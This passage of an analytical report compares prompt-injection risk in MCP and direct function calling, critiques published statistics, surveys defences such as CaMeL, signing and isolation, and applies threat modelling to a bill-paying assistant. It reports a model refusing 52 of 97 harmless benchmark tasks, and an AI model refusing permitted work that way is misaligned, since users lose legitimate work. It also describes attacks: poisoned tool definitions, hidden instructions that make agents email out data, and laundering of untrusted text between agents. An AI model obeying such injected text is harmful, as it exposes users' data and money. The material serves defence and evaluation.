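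They attribute MCP's higher rate to its standardised way of passing prompts and its persistent sessions. They didn't test a version without sessions, so this is a guess. The explanation would also apply less to connections that use the 28 July 2026 revision, which removed sessions from the protocol.

### Results that don't fit together

Gasmi and colleagues report two sets of success rates for simple attacks. MCP does worse than function calling where they compare simple attacks with composed ones (60% against 56%), but better where they compare their results with earlier benchmarks (38.7% against 45.3%). Their rates for composed attacks also differ, with 51.32% for MCP in the first passage and a range of 67.4–73.8% for composed attacks in general in the second.

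The overall attack success rate for function calling, 73.5%, is hard to reconcile with the rates by complexity. If 40% of attacks were simple and succeeded 56% of the time, and 30% were composed and succeeded 70% of the time, the remaining 30%, which were chained, would have had to succeed every time. The highest rate reported for chained attacks is 96%.

The chained attacks raise a bigger question. Gasmi and colleagues define the success rate of a chain as the product of the success rates of its steps, where each step depends on the one before:

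ASR(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step k | all earlier steps)

Measured attack success rates rise steeply with the number of steps. In the Azure function-calling build, the rate rose from 35% with one step to 95% with five. For MCP with models on AWS, it rose from 51% to 91%. Multiplying one factor per step can't produce these increases, because no factor can be larger than 1.

One possible explanation is that they counted a chain as successful if any of its steps worked. With five independent steps, at least one works in 88% of attempts if each step succeeds 35% of the time, and in 97% if each succeeds 51% of the time. These figures are much closer to the reported rates than the formula's results are. The refusal rates also fit this explanation. At five steps, agents in the Azure build refused in 32% of attempts while 95% of attacks succeeded, so at least 27% of attempts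 must have counted as both a refusal and a success.

It's also possible that the longer chains contained stronger attacks, in which case the rise would reflect the choice of attacks rather than the number of steps. Either way, the 91–96% range isn't good evidence that attackers can usually complete five dependent steps in a row, and it doesn't support the conclusion that function calling is worse because failures spread through it faster.

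### How large is the "protocol amplification"?

Maloyan and Namiot conclude that MCP "amplifies" attack success by 23–41%. In their table, the success rate of attacks through MCP is 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points higher than that of attacks through direct calls, so their range seems to leave out the smallest gap. The range doesn't match the relative increases either, which are 53%, 83% and 211%.

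Elsewhere the paper puts the increase at 7–15 points and compares its MCP results with figures published for the original benchmarks. That comparison is weak because the InjecAgent figures come from GPT-4, which wasn't one of the paper's three models. The paper also lists an MCP result for Agent-SafetyBench, another benchmark, although none of the paper's 847 scenarios were adapted from it.

The overall rates are a smaller problem than they first appear. The baseline's 26.4% is the plain average of its three attack types. MCP's 52.8% matches neither the plain average of its four types (57.1%) nor that of the three it shares with the baseline (53.7%). Maloyan (2026) later repeated the comparison without the sampling row in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Namiot, giving 53.7% and correcting the range to 16.6–41.6 points.

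Sampling attacks have no counterpart in the baseline, so a fair comparison leaves them out. The gap is then 27.3 points, slightly more than the published 26.4, so including them doesn't explain why MCP did worse. The thesis has the same three models, number of scenarios and rates for each shared attack type as the January 2026 paper, so it corrects that paper but doesn't independently replicate it.

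#### The sampling results

Sampling attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% against GPT-4o and 72.1% against Llama 3.1 70B. These are the highest rates in the main comparison, and they depend on how the host handles a server's request for a completion.

Maloyan and Namiot say they analysed "v1.0" of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, from December 2024. No revision of MCP dates from that month, and even in the original revision the client declares sampling, not the server. They also don't mention anyone reviewing the sampling requests in their test. If the client ran every prompt automatically, the results apply to a host that ignores MCP's advice to let a person review each request.

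Many hosts may not support sampling at all. *MCP Clients*, an unofficial guide from modelcontextprotocol.info, checked the vendors' documentation for five hosts and found sampling only in that of Visual Studio Code. Cursor's documentation doesn't mention sampling. That doesn't prove Cursor lacks it, but Maloyan and Namiot may have seen no label on sampling messages in Cursor simply because there were none to label. In the Model Context Protocol project's own list, *Example Clients*, which the community maintains, only two of the first 16 clients, AIQL TUUI and Amp, support sampling.

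The sampling rates thus show a risk for hosts that accept such requests without review. They are weak evidence about a typical MCP host, and they become less relevant each year now that the maintainers have deprecated the feature.

#### The unexplained gap

The results for the other three attack types are harder to dismiss and harder to explain. A model receives the text that the host puts in its context, not the protocol messages that pass between client and server. If the tool definitions, attack text and prompts really were the same on both sides, the model should have received nearly the same input, and the attacks should have succeeded about equally often. But the success rate for attacks that spread between servers tripled.

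The models' context must have differed between MCP and function calling, or Maloyan and Namiot must have counted success differently. The host may have placed an MCP resource in the user's message and a function's output in a tool result. That could matter a lot, since Ye and colleagues found that injections work better when they resemble text from the user. The MCP setup may also have had more tools, or tool names that included a server's name. Maloyan and Namiot logged every protocol message but didn't publish the final contexts the models received, so nobody can check these explanations from the paper.

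Their test of larger setups leaves the same doubt. They connected between one and five servers, one of them hostile:

| Connected servers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 78.3% |

This is useful evidence that each additional server can increase the risk. But having more built-in tools also gives an attacker more to exploit, and the team didn't test a function-calling agent with the same number of tools, so the increase may come from the number of tools, the number of servers or both.

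### Newer evidence

Both experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. No independent team appears to have repeated either one, and there seems to be no published like-for-like comparison on the leading models of 2026.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 2,000 attacks against ten models, including GPT-5, with 405 tools that the agents actually called through MCP. Attack types already known from function calling succeeded about 20% of the time on average, while those that Zhang and colleagues class as MCP-based averaged 39–46%. This difference does not show that MCP is less safe than direct function calling, because every attack went through MCP and the benchmark did not test the same attacks through direct function calling.

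Several of its attacks don't need MCP. In one, a hostile tool returns a fake user message asking for a more urgent task. In another, it returns a fake error message with instructions that the agent must supposedly follow to get the result. The operator of any outside service could send the same text in reply to an ordinary function call, so the higher rates may mean only that these are better attacks.

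In Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 test of poisoned tool definitions, attack success rates varied far less between most frameworks than between models. This suggests that the software between the tool and the model matters little when it passes on the same text, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't set out to compare MCP with direct calls.

The gaps measured on older models are also hard to apply to newer ones. If an attack on a newer model succeeds 1% of the time with direct calls, nobody can predict from a 2024 model whether MCP would raise that to 2% or to 28%. An increase to 2% would roughly match the ratio in Maloyan and Namiot's overall result, while an increase to 28% would roughly match the difference in percentage points.

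### What would a fair test hold constant?

A fair test has to separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of using tools that outsiders control. This takes four versions of the same agent:

| | The developer controls the tools | An outside party controls the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Direct function calls | Version A | Version B |
| MCP | Version C | Version D |

Comparing A with C, or B with D, shows the effect of MCP, while comparing A with B, or C with D, shows the effect of the outside party. A company choosing between its own tools and third-party servers may care most about A and D, but those versions differ in both protocol and supplier, so comparing them can't show which one caused a difference. Version B is unusual in practice because the developer has to build a way to load outside definitions without MCP, but it is needed to separate the protocol's risk from the supplier's.

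When researchers compare protocols, the model should read the same text under each one, including the names and order of the tools, because names alone can change the result. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), adding threatening words to tool names shifted attack success considerably in two benchmarks, one of them MCPTox, but only slightly in AgentDojo. A host that adds a server's name to each tool name could cause a similar shift. Researchers should save the complete context from every run and compare the contexts from the two protocols. If the contexts match and attack success rates still differ by more than chance, the difference must have another cause, perhaps how the host executes or approves calls.

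The test should give the attacker the same access in both versions. An attacker who can alter traffic to the model provider in one version must be able to in the other, and an attacker who controls a tool must control its definition and results in both. The test should also fix the number of attempts, the approval settings, the permissions behind each tool and the MCP revision. Sampling and other optional features should be off in the main comparison. Researchers can then turn them on one at a time to measure what each adds.

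Researchers comparing interfaces also have to check that the agent used the one they gave it. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, compared the cost of MCP with that of ordinary command-line programs. They ran the same software task through seven agent applications and found that agents often ignored their assigned interface. The cost ratio between MCP and the command line ranged from 0.43 to 29 across 13 matched pairs, so the result of testing only one application would have depended heavily on which one was chosen. The study didn't measure security, but a security comparison run on a single application would have the same weakness.

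In one of their setups, a wrongly written credential made the MCP server fail on every call, yet the run looked like an ordinary partial failure. Before they corrected this mistake, more than 40% of the money spent on MCP runs had apparently bought no completed work, compared with 12.9% afterwards. In a security test, a broken server like this could look like a successful defence, because an attack can't succeed through a tool that doesn't work.

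The researchers should therefore also give each version legitimate tasks and report how many it completes. They should judge attacks by their effects, such as whether the money moved or the file reached the attacker, as AgentDojo does. Alier Forment and colleagues checked ordinary tasks in a similar way, by inspecting the code repository instead of trusting the agent's report.

Choosing the attacks in advance prevents a team from picking those that favour its argument. Liu's test of permission systems for agents is a partial model. Before the main test, Liu set a rule to rank four families of attack by how well they worked against an unprotected agent and use the strongest two. Liu also kept the number of attacks in the denominator fixed and reported uncertain outcomes separately. A team comparing function calling with MCP should choose attacks that are strong against each, because an attack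 tuned only on function calling may be badly worded for MCP.

Current models would also require a much larger test. At the 0.4% success rate that Shaikh and Montaruli found for Claude Fable 5, 847 scenarios would produce about three successful attacks. A team would need about 2,300 independent attempts on each side to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 2% rate. Attackers who adapt their text over several attempts would raise the rates and make differences easier to detect, if both sides face the same number of attempts.

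The team should publish the results for each type of attack along with any overall rate. A hospital whose agent reads patients' emails faces a different mix of attacks from a bank worried about tampering inside its own network, and each could then calculate an overall rate for its own mix.

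## Which defences reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Most defences work whether or not a shared protocol is less safe than direct function calling, because they act on things both designs have: the model, its context, the tools' permissions and the user's approval. Only a few act on the connection between host and server. The drawbacks are usually easier to see than the benefits, because a defence that blocks attacks tends to block some legitimate work too.

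### Training the model and filtering what it reads

Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of injected text until it learns to ignore instructions from sources with little authority. This training requires no change to the application and can help against hostile text anywhere in the context, including tool definitions.

The newest models do well on fixed tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. With no added defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 cases against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

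GPT-5.5 is still vulnerable despite that zero. Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoned tool definitions worked on it 12.4% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the zero, because adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model tested at large scale. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues more generally that attackers who tailor their text to a particular defence can get past most published defences.

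A cautious model may also refuse legitimate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. The model still completed 69.1% of the 97, so some of the refusals can't have ended the task, which makes the count hard to interpret.

A filter checks or rewrites text before the model reads it. DataFilter, for example, uses a separate model to delete hostile instructions from a tool result. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Developers can add any of these defences to an existing agent, but they all depend on a model behaving as intended, so they can't guarantee that an attack will fail.

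### How counting rules change a filter's score

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited each decision made by their filter, CASCADE. The filter checks each text against rules, compares it with known examples, and then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. They ran it on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them hostile.

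To report a detection rate, they had to decide whether a referral counts as a detection:

| | Referrals and refusals count | Only refusals count |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile texts caught | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 11.70% | 1.51% |

Both columns describe the same run, in which CASCADE refused only 51 texts and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of the total, to a reviewer. At ten seconds each, the referred texts would take nine and a half hours to review. The left column makes CASCADE look like a better detector than it is, because most of the decisions were left to the reviewer.

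The low false-alarm rate in the right column is misleading too. All 23 refusals of harmless texts came from a component that was designed to check tool output but that CASCADE ran on the beginning of the input. The component reacted to words such as "password", so it refused a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

An optional review by a local language model cut referrals to 38.6% of the texts and raised the share of hostile texts refused outright to 42.28%, but it also refused 4.73% of the harmless texts. The model reviewed roughly a third of all the texts and took about 2.5 seconds for each. If referrals count as detections, the versions with and without the review have identical scores.

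The choice of test texts also inflated the results. About two-thirds of the texts were embedded in one of five fixed templates, four used only for hostile texts and one only for harmless texts. A rule based only on the template caught 72.84% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 61.05% for a rule engine with 93 patterns. On distinct texts without templates, CASCADE flagged 85.84% of the hostile ones and 21.13% of the harmless ones.

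False alarms matter more in real use than these percentages suggest, because most traffic is harmless. If one text in 1,000 were hostile, a filter with the rates in the table's left column would flag about 120 harmless texts for every attack it caught.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also checked six other published MCP defences and found a usable false-alarm rate for only three. One, MCPShield, has a model assess a tool at three stages of its use. It raised the average protection rate against 76 malicious servers from 10.05% to 95.30%, but it also refused between 2.35% and 29.41% of requests on harmless servers, depending on the model. Another combines signed tool definitions, vetting by a language model and simple rules. With everything switched on, it wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless requests and cut task success from 93.5% to 78.4%. The six teams used different attacks and counting rules,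 so nobody can rank the defences from the published figures.

### Pinning, signing and scanning tool definitions

Pinning is the simplest defence against a changed tool definition. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact definition. If the hash of a definition it receives later is different, the host asks the user to approve the tool again. A host can do this under any revision of MCP without the server's help, but none of the eleven frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined did so.

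Pinning doesn't show who wrote the definition. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that adds signatures:

1. The tool's provider signs the whole definition, including its version and the permissions it needs, with a private key.
2. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key, and hides, flags or blocks a tool that fails the check.
3. The user approves the tool, and the client stores the version and a hash of the definition.
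4. If either changes, the client asks for approval again.

An attacker can copy a trusted tool's name and description but can't produce its provider's signature without the private key. ETDI's signed definitions therefore make look-alike tools much easier to detect, as long as the client knows which key belongs to which provider. They also make it possible to detect a rug pull that changes the definition.

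But a signature only proves where a definition came from, so a hostile provider can sign a poisoned description and pass the check. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" mainly for impersonation, so their claim to prevent it doesn't cover most of the attacks that MCPTox tests.

Changes to the server's code are also hard to catch. In one example from the ETDI paper, the operator of a wallpaper tool changes the server so that it also uploads the user's financial documents. ETDI lets a provider include a hash of the tool's declared interface, but the hash stays the same if the operator changes only the code behind that interface, as happened in the `postmark-mcp` theft.

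Bhatt and colleagues wrote a working version but report no attack success rates. They acknowledge that providers would have to manage keys, users would see more approval requests, and the system would help little without wide adoption. Its token handling also needs revising, because the host passes the user's token to the MCP server, which forwards it to the tool. If the tool is a separate service, this violates the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP, which bans forwarding tokens.

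Unlike signatures, scanning checks for hostile wording. MindGuard, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also checked, examines the model's attention patterns to see whether a poisoned definition influenced a call. At a strict setting, it caught 91.2% of attacks with 0.9% false alarms, while a looser setting raised false alarms to 38.9%. It needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses someone else's model through an ordinary API can't use it.

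It is also unclear how many poisoned definitions there are for a scanner to find. According to Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, the 5.5% rate from the study of 1,899 servers came from a random sample of only 83.

### Keeping untrusted data away from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, so it doesn't need the model to recognise an injection. A privileged model makes the plan, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces this division to a design that Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL adds labels that record where each value came from and who may read it.

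Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the company's job applicants on Slack. One applicant has hidden an instruction in the records to email all the data to an outside address. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the records and stores them with their labels, without showing them to the privileged model.
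3. The quarantined model reads the records, including the hidden instruction, and writes the summary.
4. Before the Slack message goes out, the interpreter compares the summary's label with the company's security policy. If Julie isn't allowed to read applicant data, it blocks the message.

The program from the first step might look like this:

```python
records = query_database("all job applicants")
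summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these records", records)
send_slack_message(recipient="Julie", text=summary)
```

The hidden instruction can distort the summary, but it can't send an email, because the program contains no line that does so.

An attacker can still try to misuse a line that the program already contains. If the user had asked the agent to message the recruiter named in the records, a hostile applicant could replace the recruiter's name. The plan would stay the same, so only the labels would show that the recipient came from untrusted data. A policy could then block the message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL blocking an altered recipient address in this way, and reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

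CaMeL protects less against tool poisoning, because the privileged model has to read the tool definitions to write its program. Reading them is reasonable when the application's developer wrote them, but a third-party MCP server can send a poisoned definition directly to the model that CaMeL is meant to protect. An MCP host that uses CaMeL therefore also needs a way to vet definitions.

#### When one agent gives instructions to another

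Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap by splitting the applicant task among three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One queried the database, one sent notifications, and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator requested the records, had them summarised, and put the summary into its instructions to the notification agent. That agent treated the instructions as a trusted request from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden text and added a line that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

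Each agent had followed its own rules, but the untrusted text had become trusted as it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and show that any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can combine calls in ordinary ways.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool output, and data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model can't read. A similar problem could arise if an MCP server runs its own agent. The host and the server would then both have to support the two-part message.

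The table shows what the added protection costs. "CaMeL" here means that each agent has its own protection, without the two-part messages.

| Model | Attack success: none / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: none / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
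| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

For GPT-4.1, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but halved the number of completed tasks. For GPT-5.5, it stopped no attacks beyond those the model already resisted, and multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by about 21 percentage points. That tradeoff may still be worthwhile against an attacker who adapts, but this benchmark can't show that.

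Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest for the strongest models. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only 8 points with multi-CaMeL, but Fable 5 lost 20.5. A company might reasonably accept such losses for payments but not for research or programming.

Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can read a result, notice that it needs another tool and call it, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already allows for it. The privileged model also needs the format of each result in advance to write the program, so the researchers added an output description to every tool. A developer can write these descriptions once for the application's own tools, but the developer of an MCP host depends on what each server provides.

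Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's security policies in their experiments, so the results measure only how well it protects the plan. Turning the policies on would give more protection, but the agent might complete fewer tasks. The interpreter also has a known flaw. If a program uses something in an untrusted document to choose between two values, the chosen value may keep a trusted label even though the document's author influenced the choice.

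### Looking for suspicious flows of information

*MCIP* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to track data through an agent. The system logs each step as a flow with five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the data concerns, the type of information, and the rule under which it may move. A second model, the guardian, reads the log and decides whether something is wrong. For example, a user's weight and height can appropriately go to a body-mass calculator, but an email tool would be the wrong recipient.

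The guardian is a small function-calling model that Jing and colleagues fine-tuned on 13,830 synthetic examples. They tested it on ten kinds of risk and one safe category:

| Test | Before training | After training | DeepSeek-R1, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell safe from unsafe | 57.43% | 75.73% | 67.37% |
| Name the kind of risk | 13.35% | 54.16% | 42.28% |
| Name the kind of risk, with unfamiliar functions | 14.42% | 41.64% | 49.42% |
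| Call functions correctly | 72.04% | 65.79% | 56.89% |

The training helped a lot, but the guardian still misjudged about a quarter of the cases in the simplest test. On unfamiliar functions, which an MCP host normally encounters, it did worse than DeepSeek-R1, a general model without this training. The loss in function-calling accuracy matters only if the same model also runs the agent.

These are classification scores, not attack success rates. Jing and colleagues didn't simulate specific attack techniques or measure how many attacks the guardian would stop in a running agent. CaMeL's interpreter blocks forbidden calls according to fixed rules, whereas the guardian relies on classification, and a well-written injection might cause it to misclassify an attack. MCIP is therefore better suited to finding problems in logs than to serving as the only safeguard on payments.

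### AttestMCP and the price of isolation

Maloyan and Namiot designed AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol, in response to the weaknesses they had identified in MCP. It has four main parts:

- A certificate authority signs a statement of which features a server may use, such as tools or resources.
- Each message has an authentication code that ties its content to the server's identity, plus a timestamp and a random number that stop anyone from replaying it.
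- Sampling requests have a label that names the server they came from.
- Data can move from one server to another only with the user's permission.

When the 847 attack scenarios were repeated with AttestMCP running as an add-on to the client, the overall attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%.

| Attack type | MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection through a resource | 47.8% | 18.4% |
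| Manipulated tool response | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |

The added delay was small, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the server's certificate. The cost in completed tasks could be much larger. Maloyan and Namiot measured it separately for three levels of isolation between servers:

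| Isolation | Success of cross-server attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each transfer of data | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict separation | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Maloyan and Namiot say that AttestMCP asks the user by default, but their 8.7% result for cross-server attacks is the figure for strict separation. If the main test used strict separation, the improvement reduced task completion by about 32 percentage points. If it used the default, the cross-server rate should have been 31.7%, which would raise the plain average of the four attack types from 13.2% to 18.9%. The published figures therefore don't show that a user can have both the protection in the first table and the 87.4% completion rate in the second.

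The drop in successful attacks through manipulated tool responses also needs explaining. Certificates and authentication codes show which server sent a response, but the text may still be malicious. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP can't stop a properly certified server from sending malicious content. If the hostile server in their test lacked a certificate, the result depends on attackers being unable to get one. That assumption is weak for open-source servers, because their developers would qualify by proving control of a package-registry account, which the publisher of a malicious package already has.

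AttestMCP also depends on wide adoption. In its most lenient mode, the client accepts servers without certificates and only warns the user. Maloyan and Namiot expect people to stay in that mode if most servers remain uncertified. They didn't test attempts to bypass the system. The models they used date from 2024, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown. The sampling label matters less now that the maintainers have deprecated sampling.

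Isolation is the part of the defence with the clearest trade-off, and a host can enforce it without certificates or any change to MCP. The host could strictly isolate a server that handles payments and let a calendar server and an email server share data freely. Maloyan and Namiot applied the same isolation level to all servers in each test, so they didn't test such a mixture.

### Narrow credentials, sandboxes and gateways

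Other defences limit what an attacker can do when an attack succeeds. Examples are a narrower token in the GitHub case and the limit inside the bank's transfer function. These controls don't depend on the wording of the attack, so an attacker can't get around them by rewriting the text.

In AgentDojo, withholding tools that a task didn't need cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. However, someone has to identify which tools each task needs, and the task fails if they leave out a necessary one.

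A policy engine can make finer distinctions. In the design that Bhatt and colleagues propose, the engine is a separate program that the software must consult before each call. Each request includes the tool, the action, the target and the circumstances, such as the user's department or the time of day. The engine can also take earlier calls into account, so a rule could block the calendar tool from sending anything to outside guests once the agent has read a private repository. Someone has to write and maintain these rules, each check adds a delay, and the engine offers no protection if a component can bypass it.

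A sandbox restricts a running program to particular files and network addresses. A sandboxed calendar server can't read the user's SSH key, even if its code is malicious. But the host has to restrict the agent's file tools too, because in Invariant Labs' experiment the agent itself read the key. A sandbox also has to permit whatever the server needs for its job, so it would probably not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, which needed to send email.

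A gateway can block particular tools, limit the number of calls and keep logs. One example, MCP Guardian, adds only 3–4 milliseconds of delay, but it searches for suspicious patterns without analysing what the text means. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş note that its developers tested it on a single server and did not report a false-alarm rate.

A study of 15 MCP servers tested access control by user role, limits on the number of calls, and a prompt filter. Its summary claims that attacks fell by up to 94%, but the average reductions in its results are 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3%.

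### Asking the user

User approval can stop an attack that every other defence has missed, because the user knows what they asked for. If the agent proposes a transfer to an unfamiliar account, the user may be the only one with enough information to reject it. The delay is acceptable for rare and serious actions.

Asking the user for approval works much less well when requests are frequent. In the isolation test, asking about each transfer of data between servers cut cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 31.7%, but Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users would read each request carefully. They name alert fatigue as a likely problem but didn't measure it. Alert fatigue is when people get so many requests that they approve them out of habit.

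Suppose attacks succeed against careful users 31.7% of the time, and against users who approve everything as often as against users with no protection. If half of all users approved everything, a rough estimate is that attacks would succeed 46.5% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot got nearly the same result, 47.2%, by adding a one-sentence instruction to the system prompt not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation.

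Hosts can reduce fatigue by asking users for approval less often. They could let the agent read public data freely and ask only before it sends private data, spends money or deletes something. Skipping a question is safe only if permissions are narrow enough that a wrong answer would do little harm. The request also has to show the recipient and the data in full, which Cursor's dialog did not do in the WhatsApp attack.

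Pinning, signing and policy engines can make approval fatigue worse, because each may lead to more requests. Bhatt and colleagues accept that users would struggle to approve detailed access rules and would need summaries. These are easier to read, but the user would then be approving a summary rather than the actual rule that the software enforces.

### Which defences need the protocol to change?

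A developer who writes every tool can use most of these defences without anyone else's cooperation. An MCP host can too, but it has less information about its tools. Only signing and the certificate system require a new convention shared by servers and hosts.

| Defence | With the developer's own functions | With third-party MCP servers | Must MCP change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and filters | Mainly need to cover user input and tool results | Also need to cover tool definitions | No |
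| Pinning | Rarely needed, since the developer controls the definitions | The host compares each definition with the approved one | No |
| ETDI's signatures | Useful only if the application loads outside definitions | Servers sign, and hosts verify | Yes |
| CaMeL | The developer can vouch for the definitions and describe each tool's output | The host must vet definitions and learn the format of each result | No, unless a server runs an agent that needs two-part messages |
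| MCIP's logs and guardian | The application logs its own calls | The host logs what passes through it, but can't see what a server does afterwards | No |
| AttestMCP's certificates and message codes | Little use, since there is no separate server to identify | Servers, hosts and certificate authorities must take part | Yes |
| Isolation | The developer sets rules for each pair of tools | The host sets rules for servers it may not know | No |
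| Narrow credentials and sandboxes | The developer sets them | The user or host can limit tokens and local servers, but a remote operator controls its own machines | No |
| User approval | The application asks before risky calls | The host asks, and should also name the server that will receive the data | No |

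## What should a security analysis of a tool interface cover?

Before choosing defences, a team needs to know who can influence its agent and what must never happen as a result. Suppose a company wants an assistant that pays its bills. It has an email tool that can read and reply to suppliers' invoices, and a payment tool that sends money from the company's account. In one design, the company's developer writes both tools and connects them through function calling. In the other, the assistant is an MCP host, and two outside companies each run one of the tools on a remote server.

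The same six steps work for both designs:

1. Fix the version and the deployment. The team writes down the model, the host, where each tool runs and which calls need approval. For MCP, it also records the revision that each connection actually uses, which can differ between servers. The expense assistant uses the revision of 28 July 2026, with sampling and MCP Apps switched off.
2. List the parties and what each can write or change. The list includes people who have no account on the system. Anyone who knows the company's email address can write text that the email tool will return. Under MCP, the two server companies can also change their tool definitions and their code.
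3. Trace data and credentials across every trust boundary. The team follows one invoice from the supplier's email to the bank and notes who can read or alter it on the way. It does the same for the credentials that open the mailbox and the bank account.
4. For each boundary, state a property that must hold whatever the model does. "The payment tool is secure" is too vague to test. "The assistant pays only accounts in the company's supplier register" is specific enough.
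5. Test each property with and without the protocol, using the same emails, permissions and approval settings.
6. Report which legitimate tasks the assistant can no longer do, and what could still go wrong.

### The expense assistant

A fraudster emails an invoice that looks like a real supplier's but has a different account number. The email tool returns the invoice, the model copies the number into a payment call, and the payment tool sends the money. This fraud works in both designs. The invoice contains no instructions for the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection could pay it, and an analysis that covered only prompt injection would miss the fraud.

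The payment tool can stop it by looking up each supplier's account in a register that the model can't edit and ignoring any account number the model supplies. The table lists this property and six others.

| Boundary | Property that must hold | Function calling with the developer's tools | MCP with two third-party servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to model | No email can change which account the assistant pays | The payment function looks up the account in the register | The payment server does the lookup, or the host checks the account before it forwards the call |
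| Tool definitions to model | The model reads only definitions that the company has reviewed | The developer reviews them before each release | The host compares every definition with the reviewed copy |
| Model to payment tool | The assistant pays exactly what an employee approved, and only once | The payment function checks its own record of approvals | The host shows the full call, and the server ties the approval to that employee and invoice |
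| Model to email tool | No supplier receives another supplier's bank details | The application starts a fresh context for each invoice, and the payment function never returns account numbers | The host starts a fresh context and removes account numbers from results, but the email server's operator can still read every message |
| Payment tool to bank | The assistant can't spend more than $10,000 a day | The company limits the credential that the function uses | The company sets the limit at the bank, because the payment server's operator holds the credential |
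| Bank to model | The assistant reports a payment only if the bank has made it | The payment function reads the bank's reply | The host compares the server's reply with the bank's own statement |
| Every boundary | The company can trace each payment to an approval | The application logs each step | The host logs what passes through it, and the server companies agree to log the rest |

The properties are the same in both designs, but under MCP the company relies on others to enforce some of them. A dishonest payment company could ignore both the register and the approvals. The daily limit at the bank would still cap the loss, and the bank's statement would show it.

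To test the first property, the team sends the same false invoices to both designs, then repeats the test with the register check switched off. If the payments still fail without the check, something else stopped them, and the first test didn't show that the check works. Even if none of 100 false invoices gets paid, the true rate at which such invoices get paid could still be about 3%, and real fraudsters will write new ones that the test didn't cover.

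The register also reduces the number of invoices the assistant can handle alone. If 12 of 200 ordinary invoices come from new suppliers, the reduction is 6%. Some risk remains, because a real supplier can overcharge and a fraudster can persuade an employee to add a false account to the register.

### What the existing frameworks cover

Teams don't have to invent their list of threats. STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg described at Microsoft in 1999, divides threats into six categories:

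| Category | Meaning | Example in the expense assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster sends an invoice in a supplier's name |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone alters a payment after its approval |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An employee denies approving a payment, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | The assistant sends one supplier's bank details to another |
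| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Thousands of fake invoices use up the assistant's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | The author of an email gets the assistant to make a payment |

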